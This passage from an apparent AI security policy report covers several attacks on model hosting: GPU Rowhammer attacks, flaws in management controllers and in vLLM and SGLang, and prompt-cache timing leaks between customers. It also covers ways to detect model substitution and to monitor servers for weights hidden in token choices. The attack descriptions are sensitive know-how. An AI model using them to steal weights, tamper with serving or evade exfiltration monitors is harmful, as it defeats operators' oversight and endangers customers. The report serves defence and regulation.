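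SecurityWeek reported that flipping a single bit reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. This is possible because some bits in a weight affect its value far more than others. In a common 16-bit format, for example, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) gained control over the whole card by aiming the bit flips at the page tables, which control what memory each program can reach. A program with no special privileges could then read and change other programs' data. The researchers copied a language model's weights from the card's memory. In a separate test, they changed one instruction in an NVIDIA mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80 percent to zero. They also gained full control of the host computer.

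These attacks worked with the card's error correction turned off. NVIDIA advised customers to turn it on, but it can slow a card by up to 10 percent and uses about 6 percent of its memory. Two cloud companies that the researchers checked left it off by default on the cards they rented out.

Error correction no longer stops the attack either. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) read the rows next to their target far more often than earlier attackers had. With error correction off, an A6000 had about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the first attack. NVIDIA's error correction appears to add one check byte to every 16 bytes of data, which can repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like one, so the card changes the wrong bit and continues with corrupted data.

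With error correction on, the researchers found 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it missed, across four banks of memory. Each detected error shuts down every program on the card, and the researchers could cause about one an hour. But the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an error, and they needed less than one millisecond of that to take over the host computer. This attack works only if the computer has not enabled a standard defence that limits devices' access to memory. The undetected error let them take over even with that defence enabled. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

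The GPUThor researchers tested error correction only on the A6000, because the other three models of card on which the takeover worked were rented and they could not turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover works on all four with error correction on, which the researchers did not test. They found no bit flips on the newer cards they tested, or on chips with high-bandwidth memory, which data-centre chips such as the H100 use.

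The largest hosted models are therefore probably less exposed than a design firm with an A6000 in its office. An attacker would still have to run a program on the firm's card, but could do so through a poisoned software package. OSG (2026), a research-computing network, notes that GPUThor has no number in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities, so a company that only searches its component lists for numbered flaws would miss it.

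### The small computer that manages the server

Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart the machine or replace its firmware remotely. Censys' *CISA Warning Issued for AMI MegaRAC SPx [CVE-2024-54085]* describes a flaw in MegaRAC, a widely used controller program, that let attackers gain access without a password. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker needs only a network connection to the controller, which runs outside the main operating system's control.

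Attackers have exploited this flaw, and CISA (2025) added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025. It was the first flaw in a management controller on the list, according to *A Historic First* by Eclypsium, the security company that discovered it.

Two other flaws let an attacker bypass the firmware checks on controllers made by Supermicro, a major server manufacturer, and install malicious firmware. An attacker normally needs administrator rights on the controller to submit an update. heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* reports that one flaw existed because an earlier fix was incomplete. Supermicro had seen no evidence of attacks.

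According to the security company Aviatrix, researchers in July 2026 counted more than 36,000 controllers that were reachable from the public internet through an old management protocol, and 24,650 of them revealed scrambled passwords that an attacker could try to guess. The count covers all kinds of servers, and there is no figure for those running AI models.

NVIDIA's confidential computing should help here, because its designers assumed that an attacker might control the management controller and try to replace the GPU's firmware. Attestation would reveal the change, a defence that a server without confidential computing lacks.

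| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access to the server and control of its operating system | Forged attestation reports, and so the weights | Guarded buildings |
| GPUHammer | An ordinary program on the card, error correction off | A ruined model | Error correction |
| GPUBreach | An ordinary program on the card, error correction off | The weights, altered code, control of the host | Error correction |
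| GPUThor | An ordinary program on the card | Crashes, control of the host | Newer cards |
| MegaRAC flaw | A network connection to the controller | Control of the server | Updates and a private network |
| Supermicro flaws | Normally administrator rights on the controller | Permanent malicious firmware | Updates |

### Would the rules have stopped these attacks?

A provider that followed the EU Code's measure on confidential computing could still lose its weights to the TEE.fail attack. The machines the researchers attacked had the latest updates and Intel's highest trust status, so they would have passed a check for current firmware. The Code's access limits and inspections for data centres would protect better against this attack, but inspectors would have to notice an extra circuit board under one memory module in a building with thousands of servers. The Code lets a provider choose where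 to apply confidential computing, and it is least needed where physical security is already strong.

Secure boot, which is preferred under China's 2024 requirements, should stop malicious firmware, but the Supermicro flaws show that its check can be faulty. The firmware checks in FedRAMP, the US cloud authorisation scheme, could catch malicious firmware that secure boot misses. Secure boot does not protect against TEE.fail or Rowhammer, because neither attack changes the firmware.

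The security clause in California's SB 53 would cover a flipped bit in a model weight but not the altered instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, even though that change ruined the model just as thoroughly.

The Cyber Resilience Act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities, which applies from December 2027, may not cover Intel's and AMD's processors. The Act counts a vulnerability as exploitable only if an attacker could use it under practical operating conditions, and Intel could argue that server processors belong in guarded data centres, where nobody can attach an interposer. That argument is reasonable for a large cloud company but much weaker for a small hosting business in a shared building.

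### What a hardware bill of materials can show

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists a device's physical components, typically with their manufacturers and part numbers. The G7 guidance links to an HBOM where one exists. Like an SBOM, it is most useful after someone discovers a flaw. A cloud operator with complete lists could find every A6000 card within minutes of reading about GPUThor, or every Supermicro motherboard with an affected controller.

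A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) cannot show that the parts are genuine. A counterfeit memory module can carry the same part number as a real one, and a real controller can run malicious firmware. The list also would not include an interposer that someone added after delivery. A voltage regulator has no equivalent of a software file's hash that a buyer could use to verify it.

Some chips have built-in keys that buyers can use to check that they are genuine. NVIDIA burns a unique key into each Hopper GPU during manufacture, so a buyer can request a signed report from the chip and check the signature against NVIDIA's certificates. This gives good evidence that the GPU is genuine, but it doesn't cover simpler parts that have no keys. It also can't reveal a flaw in the chip's design, because the check assumes that the chip's root of trust is sound.

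Ruiloba Portilla describes systems that verify a server's hardware from assembly until it reaches the customer's data centre. One keeps the server from starting until the customer enters a secret known only to the customer and the manufacturer. There seems to be little public information on how often AI companies use such checks or with what results.

A dissatisfied buyer has few alternatives. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that the supply of AI chips depends on a handful of companies, mainly Nvidia for design, TSMC for manufacture, and ASML and a few others for chipmaking machines. A company that wants confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs must also use an Intel or AMD processor, and both manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. One customer would find it hard to demand a better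 product, but the small number of suppliers helps a regulator, because a requirement on three or four companies would reach most of the world's AI servers.

### Can hardware prove which model gave an answer?

Some researchers want to use the same technology to check what AI companies do. A chip could sign a certificate stating that a particular model produced a particular answer from a particular prompt. The retailer in the first example could then confirm that Claude, rather than a cheaper model, had answered its customer's question. A regulator could also use certificates to find out how much computing power a company had used for training, without seeing the weights.

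This would protect the integrity of outputs more directly than any current rule does. Much of the necessary hardware exists, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that software updates might be enough for some versions. But their report, which followed an August 2024 workshop, lists several unsolved problems. The chips would have to withstand tampering by well-funded attackers, possibly including states. The certificates must not leak trade secrets or personal data, and the system would have to work across many chip and network designs.

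The company being checked owns the chips and can open them, which is the access that TEE.fail requires. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting to the properties of generative models, assumes that Intel's processor and NVIDIA's H100 work as described. An inspector who relied on this design would need another way to be sure that nobody had extracted a key.

One alternative is to repeat a random sample of the work on separate chips that the inspector trusts. This doesn't depend on keys in the company's hardware, but the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the inspector has to decide how much difference to allow. Another is to monitor the network between the servers with devices that both sides have examined, and compare the traffic with what the company has declared, but the traffic may be encrypted, and there is far too much to store in full. Ruiloba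 Portilla concludes that no single method is sufficient, and that combining several independent ones would make cheating harder.

### Chip location and export controls

Some proposals for AI hardware have a different purpose, such as enforcing export controls. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that could report their location to show that nobody had smuggled them into a restricted country. They also discuss chips that stop working without a valid licence. Neither feature protects a model. A chip's location does not show whether its firmware has been altered or whether it runs a model faithfully.

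Licensing could create a new weakness, because someone who took over the licensing system could shut down other people's servers by withholding licences. Ruiloba Portilla notes similar concerns about misuse and the concentration of power.

Location matters to security in one respect, because the TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the server. NVIDIA's attestation does not show where a machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. Export officials mainly need to know which country a chip is in, but a model provider needs to know that the chip is in a particular guarded building.

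Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have responded to their attack by checking that a machine belongs to a known cloud company, or by accepting only individual processors known to be in secure places. A model provider could likewise release its weights only to processors on an approved list. The device register that the EU Code requires should already contain much of the information this list needs.

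## What protects the servers that run a model?

The security of these servers depends mostly on their operator, who has to install fixes quickly, keep internal connections off the internet and separate customers from one another. In 2025 and 2026 researchers found serious flaws in four widely used serving programs. Some of the flaws let an outsider take over a server or copy the model's weights. Even a secure server may run a cheaper or altered model. Researchers can now detect many such changes, but neither the EU Code's security measures nor the US state laws require anyone to check for them. Companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines often have the fewest duties.

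### The parts of a serving stack

The gateway checks credentials and often filters out harmful prompts. A scheduler then groups requests so that the accelerators, the chips that run the model, can process many at once. Worker processes, usually one for each accelerator, hold parts of the model and do the arithmetic. They keep intermediate results in a shared cache, which saves work when two requests begin with the same text. All this software normally runs in a container, and a toolkit from the chipmaker connects the container to the accelerators.

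Each part receives data from users or from another part, and many recent flaws arose because the software treated that data as safe. CoSAI warns that an attacker who controlled the filters could switch them off for particular users while everything looked normal to the security team.

### Flaws in serving software

The inference engine vLLM accepts pictures and videos as well as text. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how two faults combined to let a stranger run code on the server. When vLLM received an invalid image, its error message revealed an address in the server's memory. A program's location in memory is normally randomized among about 4 billion possibilities, and the leaked address reduced these to about eight. The second fault was in a decoder for JPEG 2000 pictures. A component list that covered only top-level packages would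 probably have missed this decoder, because it came with another library.

Orca Security rated the severity of the vLLM flaw at 9.8 out of 10. A fix was available when the flaw became public on 2 February 2026, and nobody had confirmed an attack. The flaw also affected commercial products built on vLLM, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists no workaround that meets the company's standards.

An engine can also run harmful code while it loads a model, because some models come with their own Python code. Tenable's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026) explains that vLLM could run such code before handling any requests. The first fix was incomplete. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944*, version 0.14.1 still ran the code for two families of models, even if the user had explicitly forbidden it. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* describes a later flaw, in which Python skipped a security check when running in its optimised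 mode, which companies use for speed.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that SGLang, another popular engine, had a similar flaw that let a malicious model file run code. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, got no response from SGLang's maintainers.

Messages between parts of the stack were a further weakness. SGLang's scheduler accepted messages in pickle, the format that can run code when a program opens it, without checking who had sent them. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) records that the centre notified the maintainers on 2 April and published the flaw 46 days later, having received no reply or patch. The centre states that SGLang opened this connection to the network by default. Antiproof's technical account of the flaw disputes this, but notes that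 every serving example in SGLang's official installation guide opened the connection. Users who followed the guide would have been exposed either way.

In July 2026 CERT/CC described the same mistake in SGLang's backup system, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) scores at 9.1. NVIDIA had fixed a comparable fault in its TensorRT-LLM engine in April 2025. In August 2025 it fixed three linked flaws in its Triton server, where an error message again revealed information about memory that an attacker could use to take over the machine.

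On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC published six more SGLang flaws, again with no patches available, although the maintainers had started to replace pickle. One flaw let an outsider copy all of a model's weights if the operator had set no access key. Many SGLang users run models with public weights, so this flaw matters most to companies that have further trained a model on their own data. Another flaw revealed the operator's keys. Action1's *CVE-2026-15969* gives two of the six flaws a score of 9.8.

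| Software | What went wrong | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Malicious video could take over the server | 9.8 | Version 0.14.1 |
| vLLM | Ran code supplied with a model | 9.8 | Version 0.14.0, incomplete |
| SGLang | Scheduler accepted messages from anyone | 9.8 | None when published |
| SGLang | Backup system accepted messages from anyone | 9.1 | Maintainers were replacing pickle |
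| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, 2025 | Program could escape its container | 9.0 | Version 1.17.8 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, 2026 | Data could change between check and use | 8.5 | Later than version 1.19.0 |

The container should limit the damage from flaws like these, but it can fail too. Wiz, a cloud security company, found that a mistake in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit let a malicious container take full control of its host. The Hacker News (2025) reported Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37 percent of cloud environments. An attacker could have stolen or altered the data and models of every other customer on the same machine. According to SecurityWeek, the risk was greatest in AI clouds that let customers run their own containers on shared chips. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) describes another serious flaw in the toolkit, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists all versions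 up to 1.19.0 as affected.

Other measures of exposure are rough. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* cites more than 3 million downloads of vLLM a month, but downloads are a poor guide to how many servers run vLLM or how many of those can be reached from the internet.

CERT/CC mainly advises keeping SGLang's connections off untrusted networks. This would block strangers from the scheduler and the backup system, but it would not stop a malicious model file the operator had downloaded or a malicious video a paying customer sent through the gateway.

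### Leaks between customers

Customers who share a server can learn about one another without breaking into it. A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first token, and the server caches the intermediate results. If another prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses those results and replies sooner, so a fast reply can reveal that someone else has sent that text.

Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured how caching affects vLLM's response time, using a 2,119-token prompt. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the text was new to the server and 32.8 milliseconds when it was cached. Someone who submits guessed text and gets an unusually fast reply can therefore infer that another customer recently sent the same text. *Mirage* (2026) attributes the problem to caches that operators manage for speed rather than privacy.

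Earlier researchers reported success rates of up to 100 percent, but Addagada points out that these rates are for different tasks. Recognising a prompt from a list is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one. In one study with realistic limits on time and requests, the attack recovered the disease named in a medical prompt 62 percent of the time, but descriptions of symptoms only 13.5 percent of the time. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the strength of the signal also depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the hardware and how busy the server is.

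Recent versions of vLLM match text against the cache in blocks of 16 tokens by default. An attacker who knew nothing about a block would face about 10⁸³ possibilities, but many business prompts follow a fixed form, such as a request for the transactions of a numbered account. If account numbers have eight digits, an attacker who knows the form has at most 10⁸ to try, and can check with one request whether a particular number is in the cache.

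The usual remedy is to mix a secret value for each customer into the cache's labels, so that one customer's requests can never match another's. vLLM has a setting for this. But customers can then no longer share the results for harmless text, such as a long set of standard instructions. Addagada estimates that adding the secret only where the private text begins would keep about 93 percent of the time saved, but tested this defence only in simulation. The secret does not help with caches that return a stored answer to a similar question. Those need a separate index for each customer.

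These leaks expose customers' prompts but not the weights, so the security clauses in the EU Code and the US state laws don't apply. Data protection law may cover them.

### Is the right model answering?

A customer of a hosted service sees only text and a bill. The operator could save money by sending some requests to a smaller model or running a quantized copy, so the customer may not be using the same model that evaluators tested.

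The best evidence that services substitute one model for another comes from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to well-known models without documenting their source. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model connections at three of the services, and 11 failed an identity test. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. A failed identity test is strong evidence of a different model but not proof, and the results don't show whether official services substitute models.

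*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for model substitution that doesn't need access to the weights. It uses factual questions so obscure that the official model's answers are consistent but sometimes wrong, and other models are less likely to give the same answers. The test detected all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. It also flagged 7 of 28 connections on six real platforms. One audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, so a customer could easily afford to repeat it every month.

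It is harder to catch an operator that replaces only a few answers. For open-weight models, TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer is to a trusted copy of the model:

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Here s_t is the surprise of token t, which is higher for less likely tokens. H_t is the average surprise under the model's probabilities, and σ_t² is the variance of the surprise. Honest operators use different temperatures (settings that control how varied the answers are), so the method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the answers with a score above 3.

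When a tenth of the answers were replaced, API-TAIL detected the substitution with 200 requests at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 honest services. But in one setting, where a tenth of the answers came from an older release of the same model, it never detected the substitution, so a provider that quietly kept an earlier version in service might escape this test.

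### Why exact comparison fails

One way to check a server is to run the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers, but they often differ even when the operator is honest. Computers round the result of every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because the format cannot represent 257 and rounds it down each time, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

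A server adds up thousands of numbers for each token, in an order that can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. A different order can change the result slightly. Even a tiny change can alter which token scores highest, and every later token then follows from a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with no random sampling and produced 80 different answers.

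A model's computation can be repeated exactly if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. DeepSeek has released software that gives identical results whatever the batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). An outside checker would still need the same type of chip as the operator.

### Comparing tokens with a shared seed

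DiFR accepts small rounding differences but removes the other source of variation, the random draw. It works in four steps:

1. The operator and the checker agree on a seed, and the operator generates the answer as usual.
2. The checker gives the prompt and the finished answer to a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the scores for every position, so checking is much faster than writing the answer again.
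3. The checker uses the seed to reproduce the random numbers and works out which token should have come next at each position.
4. If the operator's token is different, the checker measures how far behind it was.

For the Gumbel-max trick, which vLLM uses, the gap is

gap = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c)

where ℓ is the model's raw score for a token, T is the temperature and g is the random number. The letter v marks the checker's token and c the operator's.

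In the earlier example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If the temperature is 1 and the seed gives them the random numbers 0.20, 1.30 and 0.40, adding each number to the natural log of its token's probability gives totals of about −0.16, −0.09 and −2.60. The second token has the highest total, so the sampler should pick it. If the operator returned the first token instead, its total would be only 0.07 below the highest, which rounding might explain. A gap of 2.51, for the third token, would be suspicious.

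In tests with three open-weight models, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between honest operators and the checker. When an operator cut the weights to 4 bits, DiFR detected it almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a less precise cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. One model's output varied more between types of chip, and the basic method could not reliably detect a small change in that model's sampling temperature unless the checker used the same hardware as the operator. The operator does no extra computing, and the checker can test a random sample of answers.

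A second version compares compressed copies of the model's internal calculations, and it detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. It doesn't need a shared seed, but it doesn't check the sampler. The token comparison does check the sampler, so it could expose an attacker who had replaced the operator's random numbers.

Both versions require the weights, so an ordinary customer cannot use them on Claude. The checker's sampling software must also match the server's exactly. Rinberg and colleagues note that Ollama, a program for running models locally, skips the random draw when only one candidate token remains. A checker that did not skip it would use the wrong random number for the next token. DiFR's experiments also left out speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them.

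The same comparison can help keep weights secret. An attacker who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in the choice of tokens, but those choices would not match the seed. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds up the mismatches over whole answers, so that a company can monitor a server indefinitely with a fixed limit on the risk of ever raising a false alarm. Because of rounding, an attacker could still hide about 0.1 bits per token in the worst case, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*. At that rate, extracting a terabyte of weights would take about 80 trillion tokens.

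### Audits and cryptographic proofs

A provider could prove that it ran the right model while keeping its weights private. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this for a small random sample of requests. The provider first publishes a commitment, which identifies the model without revealing it. When an auditor picks a request, the provider proves how far its calculation was from an ideal, full-precision one. If the provider cheated on a tenth of requests and each audit of a false answer had only a 1 percent chance of exposing it, about 3,000 audits would catch the provider with 95 percent probability.

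The method reduced the server's throughput by around 1 percent. It can also detect a provider that charges customers for hidden reasoning tokens it never generated. But Guo and colleagues assume that the provider is trying to save money and cheats on at least 10 percent of requests, so the method would probably miss an attacker who altered only a single customer's answers.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) goes further and proves every step of an answer, including the random draw. The seed depends on a number supplied by the customer, so the provider cannot pick a favourable one. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the answer and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, which is too expensive for every chat message but affordable for an occasional audit.

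Sable has to replace ordinary arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. In one test, the converted model's first choice of token matched the original's at only 86.3 percent of positions, so evaluators would have to test the converted version. Sable's proofs also gradually reveal the weights, which limits it to open-weight models. Solberg describes a similar system from Anthropic, FlashProve, that hides the weights but does not check the sampling.

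| Method | What the checker needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | Access to the official service | About $0.67 per audit |
| API-TAIL | The weights | Under $0.16 in fees, and a few minutes on one chip |
| DiFR | The weights, and usually the seed | One pass through a trusted copy |
| IMMACULATE | The provider's cooperation | About 1% of throughput |
| Sable | A commitment to the weights | 41–50 times the computing time |

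All five methods compare a server with a reference, so they cannot show that customers are getting the model evaluators tested unless the evaluators recorded which model it was.

### Who has to secure the server?

A hosted service has the most duties. If its model is in the AI Act's most capable class, Article 55 applies, and the Code's interface measures limit who can access the weights. NIS2 may apply too. But sending a customer's requests to a smaller model than the one they paid for neither steals nor modifies weights, so the security clauses in California, New York and Illinois would not cover it. The customer would have a better case under consumer protection or contract law. Those laws may be little help against the resellers in Zhang and colleagues' study, because individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services.

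Cloud operators' duties come mainly from NIS2 and their contracts. Operators have to handle vulnerabilities in their own systems, which would include the container toolkit on machines they manage. If a customer rents an empty machine and installs vLLM, the customer normally has to update vLLM.

Suppose a law firm in the EU uses SGLang to run Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on its own server to summarise clients' files. The Code's security commitment does not apply to published weights. SGLang's volunteers have no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, and neither does the firm, which only uses the software. NIS2 does not cover legal services, and the summaries are not a high-risk use under the AI Act. When CERT/CC published the unpatched flaws in July, none of these laws required anyone to fix SGLang or disconnect the firm's server.

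The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) partly fills this gap. It requires appropriate security for the personal data in the files and for the systems that process it. The GDPR would not apply if the firm used the model only to draft standard contracts with no personal data in them.

Some other companies that run their own models have more duties. A large hospital would come under NIS2, and a bank under the EU's rules on financial technology. A company that builds its own program to rank job applicants counts as the provider of a high-risk system, so Article 15 will apply to it from December 2027. A company can also buy a commercial version of vLLM, whose manufacturer will have to provide security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act from the same month. The gap is widest for ordinary businesses that use free software. Maor (2026) warns in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI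 and What to Do About It* that many organisations adopt open-weight models for cost, privacy and control without addressing the risks.

Like the Code's exemption for weaker models, lighter rules here make sense for theft but not for tampering. The law firm could at least check its server more easily than customers of a hosted service could check the one they use, because the firm has the weights and controls the seed.

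## What further obligations could regulators impose, and how would they check them?

Regulators could require companies to report break-ins, list and sign the software on their servers, allow outside testing, or hold a licence. Experience in other industries suggests that such duties work poorly when only the companies themselves check compliance. A rule that every file on a model server must match a signed record would have blocked several known attacks. A rule on random number generators would have prevented very few, although a log of the seeds could help an auditor find tampering later.

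### What RAND learned from other industries

Mitch, Malone and colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied how the United States enforces security in other risky industries in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025). They reviewed existing rules and literature, and in early 2025 held 17 interviews with people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They count seven sets of rules, but their overview lists eight, including the cloud authorisation scheme FedRAMP.

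| Rules for | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | No plant can run without a licence, and inspectors concentrate on plants with repeated problems | The study names no major failure |
| Chemical plants | Plants chose how to meet 18 security goals, with help from inspectors | Officials did not update the cybersecurity guidance for over a decade |
| Health records | Free guidance, and a public list of large breaches | Too few investigators |
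| Electricity grid | Congress made industry standards enforceable in 2005 | Some companies had not followed the voluntary version |
| Classified government work | Detailed rules that one security manager found easy to follow | High costs for small firms |
| Defence contractors | Companies had to comply to win contracts | Companies' own declarations proved unreliable |
| Federal cloud services | Three tiers of requirements, with regular scans | Delays led some agencies to use unauthorised services |
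| Payment cards | Detailed shared rules, with room for equivalent measures | Some approved scanners missed known flaws |

Mitch and colleagues conclude that a scheme needs an overseer with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or rewards. Their evidence is strongest on verification. The US health department at first relied mainly on organisations' own assessments. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. In 2019, defence auditors similarly found contractors without multi-factor authentication. The defence department now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment.

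The researchers interviewed few current employees of AI companies and found too little public data to tell which scheme produces the best security. Their evidence is clearer on how schemes fail than on which one to copy.

### RAND's options for AI

The researchers do not recommend a single scheme. They describe four approaches and suggest choosing according to how dangerous policymakers think advanced AI is.

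The strictest option is a law that gives a federal agency power over developers of high-risk models. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Those with the largest models would also face regular audits and government penetration tests, in which authorized experts try to break into their systems. Penalties would start at about $100,000 for a late report and at $10 million for a systemic failure, with more for each day the failure continued. The total would be capped at perhaps 2 percent of revenue. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the cap would be $10 million, ten times California's maximum for one violation.

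A milder approach would extend FedRAMP to companies whose models federal agencies use. It would build on the 2022 software attestation policy, but the White House budget office withdrew that policy in January 2026, so the extension would now need a new legal basis. The other two approaches are an industry body that certifies its own members, and voluntary cooperation with no common standard. Mitch and colleagues expect these two to be the least expensive for companies and the least effective.

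The proposed law would sort developers by the computing power used in training, with the heaviest duties above 10²⁶ operations. Computing power indicates reasonably well how dangerous a stolen model would be, but not how many people altered answers could harm. Training Llama 3.1 8B took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, so Meta would have middle-tier duties for it. A cloud company that served the model to thousands of banks but developed no models would have no duties.

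### The five security levels

RAND's schemes refer to five security levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in a 2024 RAND report on model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote that report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights.

| Level | Whom it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
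| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The latest estimate puts OpenAI and Anthropic at about Level 3. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that two people familiar with security reviews of the companies had placed them at or just below that level. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), another account of the same report, puts them below it. Either way, their defences should stop most criminals but not a determined state.

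Other evidence broadly supports this. Anthropic described the protections it introduced in May 2025 as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places the leading companies at roughly Level 3, but recounts an incident that casts some doubt on that rating. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model. The group used the model and may not have got near the weights, but Level 3 is supposed to protect against insiders.

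None of these figures comes from a published measurement. *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were between Levels 2 and 3 and noted that no company states its level publicly. A regulator could require companies to have an outsider assess their level and to report the result. Under RAND's FedRAMP proposal, models that handle police or infrastructure data would need Level 4, which neither company seems to have reached.

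The levels mainly describe how well a company protects its weights. RAND has since extended them to algorithmic insights, such as unpublished training methods, which can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. But a high level would be only indirect evidence that a company's sampler and serving software are genuine.

### Nine duties, from light to heavy

There is little public data on what these duties would cost AI companies, so the costs in the table are rough judgements.

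| Duty | Who carries it | What the regulator would see | Likely cost | How to meet it only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Model provider | A published security plan | Low | Describe weak practices accurately |
| Incident reporting | Model provider and server operator | A quick notice, then a full report | Low, apart from monitoring | Keep poor logs, so that there is little to report |
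| Mandatory SBOM | Model provider and server operator | A list of components for each build | Low to moderate | File lists that nobody compares with the servers |
| Signed components | Server operator | Signed records and a log of refused files | Moderate | Sign every new file automatically |
| Attested hardware | Server operator, with the chipmaker's help | Reports signed by the chips | Moderate to high | Collect the reports but ignore failures |
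| Outside audit or penetration test | Model provider and server operator | The tester's findings | High | Exclude the weakest systems from the test |
| Certification | Model provider or manufacturer | A certificate and the evidence behind it | High, and repeated after major changes | Certify one design and run another |
| Licensing | Model provider | An application and an inspection before launch | Very high, including delays | Prepare for the inspection and relax afterwards |
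| Liability | Whoever's failure caused the harm | Evidence in court, after the harm | Unpredictable | Move the risk to a subsidiary with few assets |

Existing EU and US rules already require disclosure and incident reporting from the largest developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes also requiring inference providers, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. This would cover companies that host other developers' models, which the California, New York and Illinois laws leave out. Such a short, general duty would need detailed requirements before anyone could check compliance with it.

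A reporting duty depends on how well the company monitors for intrusions. OpenAI learned of the break-in at Hugging Face days later, from Hugging Face itself, and a reporting deadline could not have helped before then. RAND's strictest scheme partly addresses this by requiring quarterly figures on failed intrusions and on how quickly the company detected them. A report of no attempted intrusions in a quarter would suggest that the company's monitoring was poor.

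A regulator can use software to compare a server with its SBOM and signed records. Attested hardware makes the comparison harder to fake, because the chip signs a report of what the server is running. Requiring this hardware is also the first duty on the list that could force a company to buy new equipment or accept slower servers. The TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access can still forge these reports, so inspectors would also have to visit the building.

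Penetration tests are hard to pass with paperwork alone because the tester tries to break in. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) recounts how the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. A regulator would have learned less from any security plan. A failed attempt proves less than a successful one, since the next tester may be more skilled or have more time. RAND suggests using experts from the National Security Agency or CISA, who already test defence contractors free of charge. A company that hires a private tester could choose a lenient one, so the regulator should approve the tester and decide which systems the test covers.

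*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy paper, calls for independent examiners stationed permanently inside AI companies, modelled on the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. Under the proposal, government agencies would also have six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. A resident examiner could notice a change that an annual auditor would miss, but might become too close to the company.

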